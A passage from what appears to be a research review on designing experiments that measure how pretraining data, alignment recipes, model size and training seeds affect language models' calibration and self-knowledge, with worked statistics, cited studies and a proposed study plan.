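Treating every topic would reduce overconfidence by 0.16, but the measured difference between treated and untreated topics within any one run is only 0.04. If spillover were complete, there would be no difference, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that expressions of doubt don't matter. Spillover can also make the effect look too large, because the model might learn that a lack of doubtful phrases means certainty and become more overconfident about untreated topics. If overconfidence rose from 0.20 to 0.23 on untreated topics and fell from 0.20 to 0.16 on treated ones, the difference would be 0.07, although the treatment helped by only 0.04.

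To measure spillover, the researcher needs several runs with different shares of treated topics, including one with none. In the example, overconfidence on untreated topics falls from 0.20 in the run with no treatment to 0.11 in the run with 75% of topics treated, a spillover of 0.09. Treating related topics together, such as all of chemistry, keeps some of the spillover inside the treated group but leaves fewer independent units to compare. The scrambled version of the text needs its own runs, because its effects could spread to other topics too.

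The researcher could do each run as a short continuation of a published OLMo checkpoint and repeat it a few times, then give every version the same alignment training and test them on the same topics again. If SFT on a few thousand confident answers removed the difference, the pretraining text would probably not explain differences between finished assistants, even though it had clearly affected the base model.

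## Crossing base models with training recipes and repeating the runs

The effect of a change to pretraining text may depend on the alignment training that follows, and the effect of alignment training may depend on the base model. Researchers can test for this with a crossed design, in which they apply each alignment recipe to each base model. They can then estimate how much the base model and the alignment recipe each contribute, and how much the effect of one depends on the other.

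### Splitting the gap between two models

Suppose model X has an AUROC2 of 0.60 and model Y has 0.80, and they differ in both base model and alignment recipe. A researcher trains the two missing combinations and gets these scores.

| | Alignment recipe 1 | Alignment recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base 1 | 0.60 (model X) | 0.65 |
| Base 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 (model Y) |

Starting from model X, changing the recipe adds 0.05, and then changing the base adds 0.15. In the opposite order, the base adds 0.10 and the recipe adds 0.10. The recipe therefore explains either a quarter or half of the gap. The two answers differ because of the interaction, which is the difference between the recipe's effects on the two bases:

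interaction = (0.80 − 0.70) − (0.65 − 0.60) = 0.05.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. It gives the recipe (0.05 + 0.10)/2 = 0.075 and the base (0.15 + 0.10)/2 = 0.125. These shares add up to the whole gap because the rule assigns half of the interaction to each factor. This equal split is again a convention, since the extra 0.05 appears only when base 2 and recipe 2 are combined.

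The shares also depend on how we count the ingredients. Suppose recipe 2 combines new SFT examples with a new reward, and the interaction requires both plus base 2. If we count three ingredients, each gets a third of the 0.05. The base's share falls from 0.125 to 0.117 and the recipe's rises to 0.083, although no model's score has changed.

Questions about a single base model do have definite answers. The developer of model X can expect to gain 0.05 by adopting recipe 2, and the developer of model Y would lose 0.10 by going back to recipe 1. Someone choosing a recipe for a base model that doesn't exist yet would want to know the recipe's average effect across many base models, which is hard to estimate well from only two.

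An interaction can also arise because a developer tuned a recipe for one base model. The learning rate may suit only that model, or the preference pairs may contain that model's own answers. Giving every combination of base model and recipe the same small tuning budget reduces this problem.

### Exchanging instruction data between base models

Researchers have mostly used crossed designs to study behaviours other than self-knowledge. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment when it is described by its survival rate rather than its death rate. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction sets, Tulu-2 (mostly conversations) and Flan (over 1,000 language tasks). They trained every combination with three seeds and measured 32 biases in each model.

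They then asked whether models with the same base or models with the same instruction data had more similar biases. The silhouette score in the table would be close to 1 if the groups were clearly separate.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.18 | 1.33 | 0.10 |
| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 | 0.03 |
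| Chance | 1.25 | 1.27 | 0.01 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that these biases come mainly from pretraining. The base model matters more than the instruction data here, but models cluster only weakly by either one. Models with the same base are only 11% closer to each other than models with different bases, which leaves much of the variation unexplained by either factor.

The ranking also depends on which alternatives the researchers chose. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text, and the choice between two more similar base models might have mattered less than the choice of instructions. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in six publicly available models built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which supports the ranking. However, the models they trained themselves only approximated the developers' versions. The researchers used LoRA and cut Flan from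 15 million examples to 350,000, and their models' average bias scores correlated with those of the developers' versions at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

They suggest using the same design to study calibration. Grouping models by their AUROC2 in different subjects would probably not work, because Cacioli found that these per-subject profiles are mostly noise. It would be better to compare the overall scores of the four combinations and calculate the interaction, which grouping does not reveal.

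### One base model with different recipes

Sometimes developers have already trained some of the combinations of base model and recipe. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, asked models whether claims in social-media posts were true and varied the poster's job. They measured how much more likely a model was to call a claim false when the poster was, for example, a line cook rather than an executive. The table shows how this gap changed between the base and finished models. A change of 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points.

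| Base model | Meta's recipe | Tülu 3's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.002 | +0.021 |
| OLMo 2 32B | | +0.023 |

AlDahoul and Zaki conclude that the effect follows the training recipe rather than the base model. The two Llama models support this, because they share a base and only one shows the effect. But outsiders can't apply Meta's recipe to OLMo 2 without the recipe's training data, so the fourth combination of base and recipe is untested, and we don't know whether the recipe's effect depends on the base. OLMo 2 7B showed no clear change, which suggests that the base matters too. For another outcome, the direction of the change followed the base instead. Both recipes made the Llama model more doubtful of posters who called themselves Republicans, relative to Democrats, while training shifted OLMo 2 the other way.

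Whether a recipe has an effect also depends on the behaviour. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) tested whether models reproduce the direction of 141 known differences between groups of people. It found that Meta's training raised the share reproduced correctly by 16.0 points over the Llama 3.1 base, while Tülu 3's training of the same base had no clear effect. A result about one behaviour is therefore a poor guide to which of these recipes would change self-knowledge.

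Zhang and colleagues compared four recipes on Llama-3.1-8B by how often the models hedged in replies to forum posts. Recipes within a family differed by up to 76.5 percentage points when the researchers scored whole replies, but by only 19.5 when they scored the final paragraph. Hedging is a style of speech, and a model that hedges everywhere may be unable to distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones.

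Some interactions between base model and training recipe are so large that an average effect would mislead. For example, training with random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B much more than Llama. *Checking the Checkers* cites evidence that Qwen may already have seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. But *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that the instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model gained little from such training, so the starting checkpoint matters even between versions of one model.

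Two base models can also improve by the same amount on different questions. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) compared 18 post-training runs on two 1.5-billion-parameter models, using mathematics problems that the starting models rarely solved. Independent runs on the same model tended to improve the same problems. Duan estimates that a perfect predictor of their average gains would reach a correlation of about 0.9. But the gains correlated at only 0.25 between the two starting models. If confident errors behave similarly, one alignment recipe could remove different errors from different base models.

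### Swapping layers between models that share a base

Researchers can also cross parts of two models. If both descend from the same base, their layers match closely enough to run the early layers of one and pass the result to the late layers of the other. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B and seven models trained from it, switching models at layer 19 of 32. The score Y was how strongly a combination preferred the trained model's next token to the base model's, in places where the two disagreed. The interaction has the same form as before:

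[Y(trained early, trained late) − Y(trained early, base late)] − [Y(base early, trained late) − Y(base early, base late)].

In OpenMath2, a model trained for mathematics, the trained late layers raised the score on mathematics prompts by 3.43 with the base model's early layers and by 3.28 with the trained early layers, so their effect hardly depended on how training had changed the early layers. In assistants, the effect depended much more on the early layers. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the trained late layers added an average of only 0.76 with the base model's early layers, compared with 2.44 with the trained ones.

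Zhou then ran a controlled experiment to see what could cause such differences. Two copies of a model learned the same answers in four formats, but one copy was asked for each format in ordinary language and the other with an invented code. Learning the codes made a model's late layers depend more on its own early layers in all six pairs of runs, three on each of two base models. The difference between the two copies ranged from 2.1 to 9.5, so a single pair would have given a poor estimate of the effect's size.

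Zhou did not study self-knowledge, but the method could help explain an open question about concept injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that OLMo could distinguish injection trials from controls after DPO but not after SFT. A researcher could inject a concept into the early layers of the SFT checkpoint and pass the result to the late layers of the DPO checkpoint. If the combined model could distinguish the trials from controls, the SFT checkpoint's early layers must already have carried the signal. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the two halves were not trained to work together.

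### How close studies of self-knowledge have come

No published study seems to have crossed base models with complete alignment recipes and measured self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models from different families on three kinds of data about the models' own behaviour. Their experiment tests whether special training can teach self-knowledge, but ordinary alignment recipes contain no such data.

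*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) comes closer to crossing base models with training recipes. It covers six models, each fine-tuned on translation, reading comprehension and mathematics, and computes confidence in 12 ways. It measures how well confidence separates good outputs from bad ones, which is closer to metacognitive sensitivity than to calibration. This separation became worse in 112 of the 216 cases and better in 104, and the paper concludes that nobody can predict the direction of the change.

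The even split may be an artefact. Average token probability rises with a model's confidence, and average token entropy falls with it. In all 18 combinations of model and task, these two scores changed by similar amounts in opposite directions, for example by +0.626 and −0.638. If the study did not reverse the sign of entropy, it counted the same change as an improvement on one score and a decline on the other. Several other scores show the same pattern, which would produce a nearly even split whatever fine-tuning did.

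Token probability alone suggests an interaction. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the result moved in one direction for four models and in the opposite direction for the two largest, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 14B. But the study tested each model on the task it had just learned, so the training data and the test changed together. A crossed study needs the same test questions for every combination of base model and training recipe.

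### How much results vary between runs

Each cell of a crossed design contains at least one training run, and a different seed would have given a somewhat different score. This variation is a particular problem for interactions because each one combines four scores. If the scores vary independently, each with a standard deviation of σ, the interaction has a standard deviation of 2σ.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the pretraining of Pythia models at five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, to get ten seeds per size. Accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two runs of the largest model whose training error had suddenly jumped. But models with similar accuracy often gave different answers. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's κ, settled at about 0.5. If models chose evenly among four options, they would give the same answer about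 62% of the time.

Such models share a recipe but know different things, so they would make good near-twins for testing self-knowledge.

For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes with three seeds. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was up to 2 points for some recipes on most tasks. Ranking the recipes at a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, still identified the better of two recipes at 1 billion about 80% of the time. Nobody knows whether ranking by AUROC2 at a small size would work as well, but the models are public, so testing this requires no new training.

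Scores on parts of a test can vary much more across models than the overall score does. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured social stereotypes in the ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters. The overall score on one test had a range of 3.9 points and a standard deviation of 1.2, while the score for stereotypes about physical appearance had a range of 19.4 points.

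Yahia and colleagues also tested DataDecide models on the same questions. Filtering the pretraining text for quality raised the stereotype score by 3.7 points with one source of web text and lowered it by 1.9 with another, so the effect of filtering differed by about 5.6 points between the sources. If these models vary between seeds as much as Pythia's, that difference has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. This suggests an interaction between filtering and source, but they compared many recipes, and some large differences would arise by chance.

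Repeating only the end of a run takes less compute but can miss most of the variation. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes three repeats of the last 10% of a run, each trained on different text. Their average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, but the repeats shared their starting weights and the first 90% of their training.

Results also vary between alignment runs. *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains models to carry out machine-learning projects, reports success rates of 46.8%, 48.0% and 48.8% for three reinforcement-learning runs from the same SFT checkpoint. In coding, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and less than 0.5 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Error bars based only on the test questions do not include this variation. *Thinking in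 a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with new seeds and found about twice as much variation as such error bars indicated.

With a single run per arm, this variation is easy to mistake for an effect. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide when to speak in a group conversation. One reward depended only on correct decisions, while the other gave a bonus when the model's decision depended on its reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting models scored 0.520 and 0.549, compared with 0.536 before training. Repeated runs with the same reward differed enough for Mendi and Bent to treat all three scores as indistinguishable.

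### How many runs, and of which kind

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about

n = 16 σ² / Δ²

runs in each arm, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a σ of about 5 points for reinforcement learning, so detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per arm, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 99. With a σ of 1 point, four would be enough for a gain of 2 points, although the formula is somewhat optimistic for so few runs. Researchers therefore need a pilot estimate of σ for their own measure.

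For an aligned model, the variation comes from both pretraining and alignment training. The standard error (SE) of its average score is given by

SE² = σ²(base) / n(base) + σ²(post) / (n(base) × n(post)),

where n(base) is the number of independently pretrained base models and n(post) is the number of alignment runs on each. Suppose the standard deviations are 3 points for pretraining and 2 for alignment training. One base model with four alignment runs has a standard error of √(9 + 1) = 3.2. Two base models with one run each do better, at √(4.5 + 2) = 2.5, with half as many alignment runs. Adding alignment runs to a single base model can never bring the standard error below 3.

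Some evidence from BERT, an older kind of language model, suggests that pretraining can be the larger source of variation. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), average scores on a measure of gender bias varied between pretraining seeds by 0.11, compared with the 0.05 expected if the seed made no difference. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) shows how to separate the two sources question by question.

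The formula above suits comparisons between pretraining recipes. A comparison of two alignment recipes on the same base models is more precise, because an unusually good base raises both scores and cancels out. The standard error of the difference is then given by

SE² = σ²(effect) / n(base) + 2σ²(post) / (n(base) × n(post)),

where σ(effect) is how much the recipe's effect varies between base models. If it varies by 1 point, four runs per recipe on one base give a standard error of 1.7, and two runs per recipe on each of two bases give 1.6. The gain in precision is small, but using two bases also gives some indication of whether the effect is general.

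Using the same seeds in both arms can reduce noise in the comparison when the pretraining differs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares 3-billion-parameter models with and without an initial stage of training on artificial sequences. Without that stage, models trained with three different seeds scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Adding it raised the scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so the gains varied less than the scores.

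In the example of models X and Y, if each cell has one alignment run and σ(post) is 0.02, the interaction of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.04, so it could easily be due to chance. Four runs per cell would reduce the standard error to 0.02, but that figure would apply only to those two base checkpoints.

### A complete study plan

The following plan would measure how size, pretraining data, alignment recipe and release condition affect metacognitive sensitivity.

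| Part of the study | What the researchers vary | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 or 3 billion parameters, both trained on 100 billion tokens | 2 |
| Pretraining data | Expressions of doubt attached to claims a pilot model gets wrong, or to random claims | 2 |
| Pretraining seed | The same three seeds for every combination | 3 |
| Alignment recipe | SFT followed by reinforcement learning with a correctness reward, a calibration reward or a sham calibration reward | 3 |
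| Alignment seed | The same two seeds for every recipe | 2 |
| Release condition | 16-bit or 4-bit weights, each with and without a system prompt | 4 |

This requires 12 base models and 72 aligned models. The release conditions require 288 tests but no further training. All models answer the same questions with the same limit on reasoning. The researchers also test the base models before alignment, using a prompt format they can follow.

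The main measure is the AUROC2 of stated confidence on 4,000 short factual questions, chosen so that pilot models answer about half correctly. With 4,000 questions, the choice of questions adds a standard error of about 0.008 to each score. The researchers also record accuracy, calibration error and the AUROC2 of token probabilities, to see whether training changed the model's knowledge or only its reports. On questions that one seed answers correctly and another gets wrong, they compare the two models' confidence. They also test whether the models can predict their own answers and detect injected concepts, neither of which the training covers.

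With the standard deviations used above (0.03 for pretraining, 0.02 for alignment training and 0.01 for differences in a recipe's effect), the study would have roughly the following precision.

| Comparison | Standard error | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Two alignment recipes | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| Interaction of alignment recipe and data | 0.013 | 0.036 |
| Two sizes, or two kinds of data | 0.018 | 0.050 |

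The interaction is easier to detect than the effect of the data itself, because variation between base models cancels out when the interaction is calculated. Pairing seeds should make the data comparison more precise than the table suggests. Pairing will help less with the size comparison, because models of different sizes can't have the same starting weights.

Before training the models, the researchers publish the main comparisons they plan to make: calibration reward against sham, one kind of data against the other, small models against large ones, and the interaction of recipe and data. They also decide in advance how to correct for multiple comparisons and when to exclude a failed run. The analysis has to treat each training run as one independent unit, because asking one model 4,000 questions still gives the result of only one run.

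AlDahoul and Zaki took two precautions worth copying in their fact-checking study. They required each model to answer in the right format, distinguish true claims from false ones and be more suspicious of posters with a record of false claims. Five of the 11 models failed at least one of these checks. Researchers testing self-knowledge could require usable confidence ratings in 95% of replies and lower confidence on questions about invented people. They could also use the blind check of the scoring.

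The other precaution is to check for changes that training causes by accident. AlDahoul and Zaki found that training changed models' reactions to a poster's favourite colour by up to 0.029, as much as it changed their reactions to the poster's job. They counted an effect only if it clearly exceeded this drift. To run the same check for confidence, researchers could add irrelevant details to the questions, such as the asker's name, and measure how much training changes the effect of those details on the model's confidence. They should also set aside some questions to confirm any pattern they did not predict.

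### What to drop when compute is short

Pretraining uses the most compute, so the first way to reduce it is to use existing base models. DataDecide has three complete seeds for each data recipe at 1 billion parameters. It has no recipe with added expressions of doubt, but researchers could compare, for example, educational web pages with general ones. They should drop the comparison of sizes, because DataDecide's larger models were also trained on more text and most of the smaller models' repeat runs stopped early. Two data recipes with three seeds each give six base models and 36 alignment runs.

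The next thing to drop is the second alignment seed, which leaves 18 runs. With one run per recipe on all six base models, the standard error for comparing two recipes is 0.012. With two runs per recipe on only three base models, it would be 0.013, and the experiment would cover a narrower range of base models.

Another option is to train only some of the combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to a small language model in 16 of the 32 possible combinations, with two seeds each. The selection was balanced, so every run contributed to the estimate of every change. One of the changes, an extra gate in the attention layers, reduced prediction error by 0.019 when added alone to the standard model. Averaged over the 16 combinations, it had almost no effect, so testing one change at a time would have overstated its benefit.

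Training only some of the combinations makes some effects impossible to tell apart. With five changes, Sengupta could separate the effects of single changes and pairs as long as interactions among three or more changes were small. If a study varied only size, data and alignment recipe, with two versions of each, training half of the eight combinations would make the recipe's effect indistinguishable from the interaction of size and data. Dropping one of the three factors would be better for a study designed to measure interactions.

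Even a small study should keep the sham reward. Researchers who can't train any models can still test the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models trained with Meta's and Tülu 3's recipes, along with OLMo 2 32B. These fill three of the four cells for self-knowledge. If the two Llama models differed clearly in AUROC2 on the same questions and settings, the cause would have to be their alignment training.
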